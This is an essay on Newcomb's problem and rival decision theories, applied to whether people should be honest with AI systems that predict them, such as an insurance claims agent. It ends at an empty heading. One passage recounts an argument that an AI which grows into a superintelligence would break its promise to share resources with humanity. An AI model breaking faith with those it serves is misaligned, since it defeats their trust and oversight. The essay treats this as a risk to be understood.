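# When AI Predicts People: Newcomb's Problem, Honesty and Bargaining with a Superior Predictor

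## Newcomb's problem with a person choosing and a machine predicting

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A person stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and predicted her choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would two-box. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

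The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits that essay with bringing the puzzle to philosophers' attention. Nozick called the predictor a "Being". Martin Gardner printed a restatement by Nozick in his 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In it, Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. He added that the Being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose by a random event. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine about the problem, 89 favored one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a survey cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene et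 al.), about 40% favored two boxes and 31% favored one.

### Three theories of the choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the theory as judging an act by how outcomes causally depend on it, so an act is no better for merely being evidence of a good outcome. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes. If the million is in the opaque box, she leaves with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, she leaves with $1,000 instead of nothing. She takes both even if she fully expects the opaque box to be empty, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not put the million in it.

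Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person should choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had done. Someone who learns that she has one-boxed learns that she is very probably a millionaire, so a follower of EDT takes one box. Nozick thought this reasoning went wrong in other cases. He imagined a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he picks baseball, because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice cannot change who his father was, even though it may be evidence of it.

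Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory, designed so that its followers take one box from the predictor but don't give up the academic career because of the gene. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a person should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone computes or models it. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two events depend on the same computation. An accurate model of a person is like the second calculator. When she imagines herself two-boxing, she has to imagine that the model of her two-boxed as well and that the predictor left the box empty, so she one-boxes. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that someone who controls the output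 of her own algorithm also controls the output of any other copy of it. But a gene is not a model of anyone's reasoning, so in cases like that of the would-be academic, a follower of FDT does what a follower of CDT does.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for these theories to conflict. Let R be the probability that its forecast is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An evidential reasoner then expects:

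- from one-boxing, R × $1,000,000
- from two-boxing, $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R at 0.9, these come to $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. A follower of FDT gets the same figures, provided the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling her reasoning. The causal calculation does not use R. If p is the probability that the million is already in the box, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

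For other sums, the threshold is one half plus the sure amount divided by twice the possible prize, so it depends only on the ratio between them. When the prize is ten times the sure amount, the predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time. When the two are equal, no level of accuracy is enough to favor one-boxing. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran the problem with real participants and an AI system as the supposed predictor. They used a sure $1 and a possible $3, which puts the threshold at two thirds. If the predictor were 60% accurate, one-boxing would be worth $1.80 to an evidential reasoner and two-boxing $2.20, so she should take both boxes. With the same predictor and Newcomb's original sums, she should take only one.

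Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes against a predictor with 60% accuracy, even with a million at stake. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) expects that many people would still take one, although he argues for taking both. If he is right about what people would do, modest forecasting skill is enough to raise the problem in practice, and how much the predictor can offer matters about as much as its skill.

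### Acts, dispositions and policies

People disagree about the boxes partly because some are assessing acts, others dispositions or policies. An act is something done on one occasion, such as taking both boxes today. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, whether or not the person chose to have it. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation of a kind; Yudkowsky and Soares define it as a mapping from observations to actions. Someone can adopt a policy without being disposed to follow it, as with many New Year's resolutions. The predictor makes its prediction before the person acts, so it has to rely on signs of her disposition. Announcing a policy of taking one box won't help her if those signs indicate that she will take both.

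A disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is not worthwhile. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* discusses a passage in which the causal decision theorist James Joyce grants that it would have been better for him to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this gives him any reason to one-box once he faces the boxes. These positions are consistent because someone who hears about the game before the predictor examines her can cause the million to be there by making herself a reliable one-boxer. CDT favors doing so if the change is easy enough. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of CDT would eagerly make a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the prediction. After the prediction, the same commitment would only cost her $1,000. A follower of FDT doesn't need to commit early, since she always acts as she would have wanted to commit herself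 to act.

### Modelling a person's reasoning, or going by correlates

Equally accurate forecasts can come from very different methods. A predictor may reproduce the person's reasoning, using a model that weighs the same considerations she would and reaches the same decision. Or it may ignore her reasoning and use facts that tend to correlate with one decision or the other, such as age, education or past choices.

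A predictor can be fairly accurate without modelling anyone's thoughts, by using traits that correlate with people's choices. In one of Neal's invented examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% would. A predictor that uses only group membership, and randomizes some of its forecasts so as to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, can be right 77% of the time. Neal argues that only a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, far beyond present technology, could reach near-perfect accuracy like 99.99%, because a choice may depend on whether some memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during the deliberation.

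For an evidential reasoner, a prediction based on correlates works as well as one based on a simulation until she knows too much about the correlates. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in it. EDT and CDT then agree that she should take both boxes. An overall accuracy of 77%, or even 99%, is relevant to her only if nothing she knows about herself or the method gives her a better estimate for her own case. This matters for real forecasting systems, because a person who knows that a score depends on her postcode and age can often guess the score.

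How the predictor works matters even more to a follower of FDT. William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or only on how the person has acted before. Such a predictor doesn't compute or represent her reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT she should treat the link between her choice and the prediction as a mere statistical regularity and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT would seldom recommend the one-boxing that was supposed to motivate it.

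The predictor's method usually makes no difference to a causal reasoner, but Neal finds an exception. If the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated person is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, so causal decision theory can favor one-boxing.

AI systems do not all fall on the same side of this line. A credit model that works from payment histories clearly uses correlates. A language model that reads a person's messages and writes out how she would probably think through a decision is harder to place. It may be reproducing some of her reasoning, or it may be imitating how she sounds while basing its forecast on what similar people do. Its accuracy alone would not show which it is doing, and under FDT her right choice depends on which it is.

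### When the person is the one who is read

Most work on AI and Newcomb-like problems puts the AI in the chooser's place. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the chooser is a robot that must decide whether to act as though it were steering a second robot with the same source code. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) covers research in which a decision theory is a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs "Cooperate" or "Defect". *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes experiments in which language models answer a set of Newcomb-like questions. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) illustrates the appeal of making the AI the chooser. A researcher can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory, inspect its code and watch what it does in a simulated environment, so situations that would sound like science fiction with a human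 chooser can be set up using ordinary software engineering.

Here the roles are reversed, with the AI forecasting and the person choosing. She usually cannot forecast the AI nearly as well as it forecasts her, a gap called predictive asymmetry. This removes a protection that programs have when they can read each other's source code. A program can follow the rule "cooperate if and only if my opponent has the same source code" and check the opponent's code before committing itself. A person dealing with a company's AI system normally cannot inspect its code, its forecast of her or its record of accuracy. The chooser in Newcomb's problem at least knows the rule by which the predictor fills the box and has good grounds for confidence in its skill. Naito and Shirado told their participants the rule but nothing about the AI's reliability, and over 40% still gave up the guaranteed dollar.

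Newcomb's problem has an everyday version. Suppose a translator offers her services to a firm whose purchasing is handled by an AI agent. She asks for her $300 fee in advance and promises the text by Friday. The work will cost her the equivalent of $100 in time. The agent uses her messages and past jobs to predict whether she will deliver. It pays in advance if it predicts that she will, and otherwise there is no deal. Assume that courts, reviews and conscience play no role. If the agent is right with probability R, a translator who reliably delivers receives the advance with probability R and then clears $200. One who would keep the money without delivering receives it only when the agent is wrong, with probability 1 − R, and clears $300. Being reliable pays better on average once R exceeds 60%.

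But that sum compares policies, and by the time the translator has to act, the money is in her account. She can see that the agent trusted her, whereas Newcomb's chooser cannot see what was predicted. Her position is closer to a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a man from the desert only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Once in the city, a follower of CDT keeps the $1,000. So does a follower of EDT, who already knows he has been rescued and would learn from paying only that he had lost $1,000. Only a follower of FDT pays. The driver predicts these choices and leaves the other two in the desert.

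Four views of honesty towards AI differ on questions like what the translator should do on Friday and what she should have told the agent beforehand. One view is that an AI's ability to predict people gives them a reason to be reliably honest with it, because it will trust only those it expects to deserve trust. The opposite view, which draws on critics of FDT such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, is that a prediction already made gives people no reason to act differently when they choose. Others hold that people should be honest with AI systems for reasons that would apply even if the systems could predict nothing. A fourth view is that people should stay hard to predict, because an AI that can predict them so well can also use what it learns against them.

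## The view that being predicted gives people reason to be reliably honest with AI

Most of the case for this view comes from functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory discusses idealized reasoners whose predictors could be anyone, and is not about honesty towards AI. But if the argument works for a driver who reads a stranger's intentions, it should also work for an AI system that models a customer's reasoning, even if the system is much less accurate.

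### Paying the driver

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two kinds of correlation. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. If it had displayed a different number, she would have written a different number. Suppose also that her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They think an accurate prediction is like the scribe's note, because it would have been different if the chooser's reasoning had come out differently. This link is weaker, but still present, when the predictor has only a rough model of the chooser.

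Yudkowsky and Soares think that a follower of CDT goes wrong when weighing an option, because she imagines a different act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They admit that they have no general method to work out what depends on the output of a procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They add that people do something like this informally whenever they notice that someone is predicting them and take that into account.

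In Parfit's case of the driver in the desert, a follower of FDT pays the driver the $1,000 even though he is already safe and she can't make him. He treats his choice in the city as the output of a procedure that she has already worked through in her head. If that procedure ends in keeping the money, she probably left him in the desert. Suppose dying counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. A man who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because he pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other, while a man who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average.

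Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself beforehand to pay, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had done so. They apply this even to a man who has already reached the city, though it may seem odd for him to worry about whether he gets out of the desert. They also argue that parents should be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, whatever theory they hold themselves, because its followers get more of what they want. It would be strange if her parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

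Andrew Critch, in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, reaches the same conclusion by having the man doubt where he is. If the driver predicts the man by imagining him in the city, his reasoning may be taking place in her imagination, back in the desert. Critch calls it a logical fallacy to be certain otherwise. This argument doesn't need Neal's conscious simulation. For the driver's prediction to be right, an imagined man who isn't conscious must still reason as if he were, so the real man's decision procedure can't use his consciousness to tell the two situations apart.

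### An AI as the driver

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims for water damage. The agent predicts from a customer's earlier messages whether she will report her losses truthfully. If it expects her to, it puts her on a fast track and pays whatever she lists. Otherwise it requires receipts, photographs and an inspection, which take weeks and prevent her from inflating the claim. She learns that she is on the fast track before she fills in the form. Like the man in the city, she has already received the benefit of the prediction, and she could now claim for a carpet she never owned.

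A follower of CDT adds the invented carpet to her list if she expects no later consequences. A follower of FDT lists only what she lost, because the agent has already modelled the reasoning she is now going through and would probably have asked for receipts if that reasoning led her to invent a carpet.

All this assumes that the agent has evidence on which to base a prediction. Soares thinks that predictors usually do, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. They have little control over their expressions, posture and tone of voice, and others use these cues when choosing whom to hire, live with or do business with. So he regards Newcomb-like situations as normal in human dealings, and situations without any such leak as a simplification. He knows at least two people who can't hold down jobs and blame bad luck. Each thinks he is taking the best available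 option whenever he lets someone down, but neither can hide his unreliability.

A customer typing to an AI gives away clues about how she will act through her phrasing, her past claims and the questions she asks about what the insurer checks. These clues give her a reason to be honest only if they would have been different had she been going to act differently.

### How large a temptation the argument can outweigh

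The argument can be put as a condition on four quantities. Let V be what the AI's trust is worth to a person, compared with not having it, and let g be the extra she gains by betraying that trust. The AI trusts honest people with probability h and dishonest people with probability d. An honest person can then expect hV and a dishonest one d(V + g), so honesty is the better policy when

hV > d(V + g), or equivalently g < V(h/d − 1).

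If the AI is equally accurate about both kinds of people, h is its accuracy and d is one minus its accuracy. The table gives the largest temptation that honesty can outweigh, both in general and for a claimant who values the fast track at $400.

| Accuracy | Honesty wins while g is below | With V = $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.22V | $89 |
| 60% | 0.5V | $200 |
| 75% | 2V | $800 |
| 90% | 8V | $3,200 |

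For the translator who would clear $200 by delivering and could gain another $100 by not delivering, delivering is the better policy once the prediction is right more than 60% of the time. The man in the desert hardly needs a skilled driver, because his life is at stake against $1,000, and paying is the better policy once she is right about 50.03% of the time. Critch makes a similar point with a predictor that reads people perfectly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If its guesses are coin tosses, it is right 55% of the time. One-boxing still raises the expected payoff from the million-dollar box by $100,000, far more than the $1,000 that a two-boxer gains.

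Accuracy alone can mislead, because the condition depends on the ratio of h to d. An AI that trusts most people, whether or not they are honest, gives them little reason to be honest. For example, an insurer that wants to please its customers might have its agent fast-track 95% of honest claimants and 85% of dishonest ones. Honesty is then the better choice only if padding would bring in less than $47. If a suspicious insurer's agent fast-tracks 15% of honest claimants and 5% of dishonest ones, the gap is still ten points, but honesty is the better choice whenever padding would bring in less than $800.

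When h and d are equal, the AI trusts everyone alike and the argument gives no reason for honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In mid-2024, ChatGPT would sometimes give more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some users made the promise without intending to pay. Unless ChatGPT was distinguishing sincere promises from false ones, h and d were equal. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the false promise was wrong, but for reasons unrelated to prediction.

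### Why honesty should be reliable, and what it covers

If a claimant is honest except when lying pays, the AI still predicts what she will do in each particular case. Suppose she would pad a claim whenever she could gain $300 by it. Then in every such case she is one of the dishonest claimants, and the AI trusts her with probability d. Her honesty about smaller sums doesn't help her there unless the AI is judging her by those sums and fails to predict the exception.

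The argument allows some exceptions. At 75% accuracy, a claimant who values the fast track at $400 and could gain $1,000 by padding does better, on average, as the sort of person who pads. But to use this exception, she would have to know h and d for someone like her, and insurers don't publish them. She would have to guess the system's accuracy with much less information about the system than it has about her, and she has a motive to underestimate that accuracy.

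Paul Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, makes the fullest case against looking for exceptions. When he considers an option, he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. He knows this isn't literally true, but people do form expectations of him from past dealings with him and people like him, his reputation, reasoning about him and reading his manner. He thinks that basically all of these give him some reason to act with integrity, and that together they support roughly the same choices as the pretence.

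He also doubts that a low chance of discovery makes much difference. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing when Bob treats her badly. In the 5% case she has a tenth as much evidence about how people like Bob behave, so each thing she does notice should change her opinion by nearly ten times as much. She would also have to punish Bob ten times as hard to deter him. Many of these reasons are causal, so a follower of CDT can accept them. They are weaker when the AI keeps no record of past dealings, and the case for honesty then depends more on FDT. Years later Christiano wrote that he was less sure about everything in this area, but that straightforward integrity still seemed an unusually robust conclusion.

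People seem to favor unconditional honesty too. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) reports that people see someone who is honest regardless of how it affects others as more moral than someone who first finds out what the effects would be. Most people think some kind lies are ethical, but they still prefer the unconditionally honest person because they believe harmful lies do more moral damage than kind lies do good. An AI trained on human writing might judge people the same way, but this is a guess.

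The view doesn't forbid all false statements, and its own defenders don't follow such a rule. Christiano says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. Yudkowsky, in *Meta-Honesty*, points out that people can't always avoid false statements when someone asks how they are and expects to hear "Fine". He also thinks nobody can avoid the problem by consistently refusing to confirm or deny things, since a person would have to refuse even when she had nothing to hide, so that her refusals wouldn't reveal when she did.

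A white lie matters only if the AI would have trusted the person less had it foreseen the lie. A customer can tell the claims agent she is fine when she isn't, because the agent gains nothing from knowing. The same test applies to silence. A seller who declines to name her lowest price does not mislead anyone who relies only on what she says. But if the insurer pays quickly on the understanding that claimants will mention earlier leaks, keeping quiet about one is the betrayal the agent was trying to predict.

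Low stakes alone don't justify lying. The condition depends on how large g is relative to V, so gaining $4 from a lie when trust is worth $40 is the same problem as gaining $400 when trust is worth $4,000. In practice, an AI may not predict people's behavior when only $40 is at stake, and then they lose this reason to be honest. But a small lie may still become data for a later prediction with more at stake, which is a reason for honesty that CDT also recognizes.

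### When the forecast rests on correlates

MacAskill's objection that most predictors don't model anyone's reasoning is more serious here than in Newcomb's problem, because it undermines the numbers. Suppose the claims agent goes by postcode, and honest and dishonest claimants happen to cluster in different postcodes. It might fast-track 75% of honest claimants and 25% of dishonest ones, and honesty would then seem the better policy up to 2V. But padding her claim doesn't change a claimant's postcode, so her chance of getting the fast track is the same whatever she does, and honesty gains her nothing. So h and d have to be the chances that the same person would have under two different policies, and a published accuracy figure for a whole population doesn't supply them.

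A defender of the view has to concede the postcode case, but she can reply that much of the evidence that helps an AI predict honesty is less like a postcode. A claimant's past claims and the way they ask about inspections come from the same habits of decision that they will use on the form, so different habits would have produced different evidence. MacAskill would not accept all of this, since he lists knowledge of someone's past actions among the prediction methods that don't involve running their algorithm.

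Many real systems probably mix the two kinds of evidence, and then only part of their accuracy counts as a reason to be honest. Suppose the agent is right about 75% of claimants, but a claimant's policy only moves her chance of the fast track from 45% to 55%. Honesty is then the better policy only if lying would gain her no more than $89. Calculated from the 75% accuracy, that limit would be $800.

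*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. If a physical condition both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in the box, FDT recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead inspects the condition and puts the money in by hand, FDT presumably switches to one-boxing, although the change seems irrelevant. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in between, with increasingly sophisticated agents, in which a tiny difference somewhere must reverse the advice. The honesty condition is less vulnerable to this objection if a forecast can depend on someone's reasoning to different degrees. As the AI's forecast tracks a person's reasoning more closely, h and d move apart gradually, and the advice changes only where the two policies are worth about the same. But this reply requires a way to measure the degree of dependence, which Yudkowsky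 and Soares don't provide.

### What the person thinks the AI knows

Even with a predictor that is very good, the right choice may depend on what the chooser believes about its data. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, divides the chooser into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides. The believing part is not certain what the deciding part will do, and gives probability p to one-boxing. The predictor has all her data and more. It arrives at its own probability that she will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. She doesn't know what figure it has reached, so from her side the figure has a variance, σ². Hoang proves that she should prefer one box exactly when

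r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)),

where r is the sure amount and R the possible prize.

If she thinks the predictor has no more data than she has, she expects it to reach the same figure she does. The variance is then zero, so she should take both boxes however large the prize is. If she thinks the predictor is almost certain one way or the other, the right-hand side is close to 1, so she should take one box as long as the prize is clearly larger than the sure amount.

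Hoang's lemmas imply that the right-hand side is h minus d, as the chooser herself sees them. So the result carries over to the claimant, provided she fills in the form before she knows which track she is on. Suppose she thinks she is 50% likely to be truthful. If she expects the AI's figure to differ from hers by about 35 points either way, h and d are roughly 75% and 25%, and honesty is the better choice up to $800. If she expects it to differ by only 10 points, they are 52% and 48%, and honesty is the better choice only up to $33. Two claimants could therefore face the same AI and reach opposite conclusions, each reasoning correctly from what she believes about its data. A claimant who knows herself better has less reason to be honest, because the AI can add less to what she already knows.

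Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is a problem only for evidential reasoners. Hoang's chooser treats her decision as evidence about herself, so she learns little from it if she already knows what she will do. A follower of FDT has just as much reason to take one box when she is almost certain that she will do so and that the box is full. She still needs to believe that the AI has enough data to follow her reasoning, so her decision also depends on its data, though in a different way.

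Hoang suspects that the gap in knowledge is often large. Social media companies invest billions in predicting what users will click on, and users often click without paying much attention to their decisions. He thinks it reasonable to say that algorithms can already predict many of those decisions better than the users can. Someone filling in a detailed insurance claim presumably pays more attention than these users do.

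### An AI with no motive to reward honesty

Yudkowsky and Soares, who did the most to develop the argument, also give a reason to doubt that AI systems will keep their promises. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* they imagine people letting a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to use part of the universe's resources for a future that humans would consider wonderful. They expect it to break the promise. They think human honor is an evolutionary shortcut, because an instinctive distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct for keeping only the promises that benefit the person who made them. They see no reason why training an AI should produce the same shortcut, and nobody can punish the AI once it is a superintelligence.

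FDT doesn't make the deal work, because a past promise gives an agent a practical reason to act only if those who accepted it could tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to someone who would pay $8,000 for a working car but can't tell which cars work. Salesmen who notice this will bring out the broken ones. At their institute, MIRI, researchers wrote programs that could read each other's source code, including one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when written in different programming languages. People can't read an AI's mind in this way, so they can't predict whether it will keep a promise as the driver does with the hitchhiker, though an AI may be able to predict this about them.

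In the honesty condition, V therefore has to be what the person actually receives. If an AI offers rewards for honesty but delivers them only half the time, every threshold in the table halves, and at 90% accuracy honesty is the better choice only for temptations up to 4V. If it never delivers them, even the smallest temptation outweighs honesty.

But the driver in the desert needn't be kind, or even care about honesty. She wants $1,000 and rescues the people who will give it to her. The claims agent is in a similar position. Its operator saves the cost of an inspection by fast-tracking a truthful customer and loses money by fast-tracking a dishonest one, so it has a motive to sort them, whatever the agent's own character. The agent also moves first, putting the customer on the fast track before she fills in the form, so she isn't relying on a promise. The reply is much weaker where the reward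 comes after the honesty, and it fails where the AI needs nothing that depends on people's word. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares calls it a common confusion to think that agents who follow theories like FDT are genial. His example is the hope that an AI bent on making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds.

Lying to such an AI may not work either. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, from the same supplement, argues that a capable AI is hard to keep in a false belief because each fact is connected to so many others. To convince an AI that the Earth is flat, someone would have to keep it from learning about shadows, tides and how distant ships look on the horizon. An invented carpet is also connected to other things, such as shops, bank statements and photographs of the room, but a translator's private intention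 to keep her advance has hardly any such connections.

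## The view that a finished prediction gives no reason to act differently

The claimant is already on the fast track when she opens the form for her water damage. Suppose that adding an invented carpet would bring her $300, that nobody will check the claim afterwards, that she will never deal with this insurer or its data again, and that she doesn't mind lying. A follower of causal decision theory concludes that the forecast gives her no reason to leave the carpet out. The extra assumptions isolate the forecast as a possible reason for honesty. Someone who thinks she should be honest because lying is wrong may well be right, but that reason would be just as good if the agent had chosen her track by tossing a coin.

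### The dominance argument

One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Before the claimant knows which track she is on, there are two cases. On the fast track, padding the claim earns her $300 more than honesty. On the slow track, an inspector would strike the carpet off the list, and if there is no penalty, she gets the same amount as if she had been honest. So padding dominates, whether the agent is right 60% or 99.99% of the time. Once she learns that she is on the fast track, only that case is left, and padding earns her $300 more.

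Dominance reasoning fails when the act influences which case is true. For example, studying affects a student's chance of passing, so she can't justify not studying by arguing that she would be happier without it whether she passes or fails. Causal theorists accept this restriction, but they point out that nothing the claimant writes on the form can change a forecast the agent has already made.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", inferring the contents of the box from the choice. Two-boxers like Lewis rely on "if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than if I took both", holding the contents fixed. Once the claimant has seen which track she is on, a follower of EDT pads the claim too. Only a follower of FDT objects, because she thinks a dominated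 act can be the best one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* offers a case meant to show this.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis took his title from the taunt of one-boxers, who ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. He answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally, so the million wasn't there when the two-boxers chose. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich if it wants to. Lewis prefers to call such people "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward.

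Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this moral, and finds to his regret that they don't. If the predictor changed sides and announced that it would reward whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards, a chooser who believed it would see making that choice as strong evidence of a reward. The choice would then be rational by those same standards, which contradicts the terms of the game. So by a one-boxer's standards, irrational people can be rewarded in advance only if the reward is a surprise, and the two-boxers knew what to expect. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

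Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* continues the argument as a conversation over coffee. Erica has one-boxed and Chloe has two-boxed on a game show where an AI forecast their choices from brain scans with 90% reliability. Chloe brings up Fred, who played an earlier round with transparent boxes, saw a million dollars in one and still left behind the $1,000 in the other. Fred finished that round richer than Erica did, yet she thinks he chose badly. She replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, and that riches are a fair test only between people who face the same choice.

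Chloe eventually separates the money that people find in front of them from the money that their choices add. Over many rounds, one-boxers find $901,000 on average and leave $1,000 of it behind, while two-boxers find $101,000 and take it all. One-boxers' greater wealth doesn't show that they chose well, just as an heir's wealth doesn't show that he invests wisely. The same accounting applies to claimants. If the fast track is worth $400 and the agent is right 75% of the time, honest claimants have an average of $525 within reach and take $300, while padders have an average of $175 within reach and take all of it.

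Erica points out that this way of keeping score has an awkward result in another game. One envelope holds $20, and the other holds $100 only if the AI predicted that the player would take the $20. If the AI is 90% reliable, someone who takes the uncertain envelope averages $10. By Chloe's rule, she should still take it, because she would forgo only $10 on average, compared with $70 if she took the $20. She would win half as much as Erica on average.

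*Richness and rationality* agrees with Lewis that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. Some causal theorists are no longer satisfied with the standard answer, though. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) recalls being an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until the complaint about rewards for irrationality began to sound "self-pitying" to him. Both ways of counting seem useful to the claimant, but at different times. She should look at total income when she is choosing what kind of customer to be, but once she has the form in front of her, only what her choice adds is still open.

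### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections. His *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with a man who can keep a ruinous secret from getting out by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and refusing now can't prevent that.

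Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. But he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. He grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, which includes people who are never threatened. He prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how people came to face them, and he thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. For example, if two claimants are already on the fast track, the one who pads the claim ends up $300 richer than the one who doesn't.

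In another of his cases, even the population average doesn't favor FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them and be miserable.

One reader replied that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a man who would refuse. Schwarz answered that his predictors make mistakes. Another reader passed on the argument that the victim may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's model, in which case refusing stops the real threat. Critch makes a very similar argument about the man in the desert. Schwarz is sure that he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He also sees no argument for why the hypothetical version should matter to his choice.

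Schwarz also objects to what a claimant who follows FDT has to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares treat her decision procedure as a mathematical function, so to consider padding her claim she has to suppose that the function gives an output it doesn't give. That is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction, so by their standard, if her procedure had led to padding, the agent would have put her on both the slow track and the fast track. Yudkowsky and Soares need some other way to reason from impossible suppositions, and Schwarz knows of no good model for one. He also asks whether a procedure that led her to invent a carpet would have led her to lie about a leak last winter. If so, she may choose an act today for the sake of what a different act achieves in a different problem.

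Schwarz asks why not suppose instead that the chooser is the kind of person who pads claims, which is possible because such people exist. The honesty condition g < V(h/d − 1) needs only this supposition, so his objection to supposing impossible mathematics doesn't apply to it. But the condition is then a test of which kind of person it is better to be, and Schwarz denies that this settles which act is rational.

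Schwarz would instead make people reliable by changing what they want. A man who follows CDT and is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay. He thinks someone designing an agent to succeed in a world like this one should build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. A claimant who would pay more than $300 to avoid having lied will fill in the form truthfully, and an agent that can tell this about her will trust her.

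### Burning to death to save $100

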